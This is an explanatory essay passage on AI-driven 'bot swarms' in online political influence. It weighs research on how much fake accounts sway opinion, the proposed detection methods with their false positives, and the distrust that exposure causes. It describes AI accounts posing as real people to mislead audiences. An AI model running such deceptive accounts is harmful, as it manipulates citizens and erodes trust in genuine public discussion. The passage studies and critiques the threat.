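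There is little evidence that fake accounts have changed many people's politics so far. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 influence operation, which had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute its limits to human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment, all of which AI could plausibly overcome. But producing text with less labour doesn't guarantee a larger audience, because a swarm of AI accounts still has to get into conversations that people care about. Schroeder and colleagues warn about what swarms could do, but they didn't test one.

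The number of automated accounts doesn't show whether the effects spread, either. Marcus's *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* cites a 2025 estimate that about one in five accounts or posts in online conversations about major events were automated. Some may have been harmless, and a deceptive account has no influence if nobody believes it. A useful trial would show people real discussions with different numbers of fake supporters, then measure what they believed and what they thought others believed.

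Platforms could look for groups of accounts whose agreement is statistically unlikely, as Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes. Schroeder and colleagues also propose software on users' devices that labels suspicious posts. Both methods would sometimes mistake real people for bots, especially people who agree because they attend the same church or have read the same article. If an election official dismissed sincere complaints as the work of a swarm, the people who made them would have good reason to trust the count less.

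Even when fake accounts are accurately detected, people who learn that a forum is full of them may stop trusting the real ones. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators may welcome exposure for this reason. This distrust could also hurt health agencies if parents stop believing that the other parents recommending a vaccine are real. Ruth's sister can still ask parents she knows in person.
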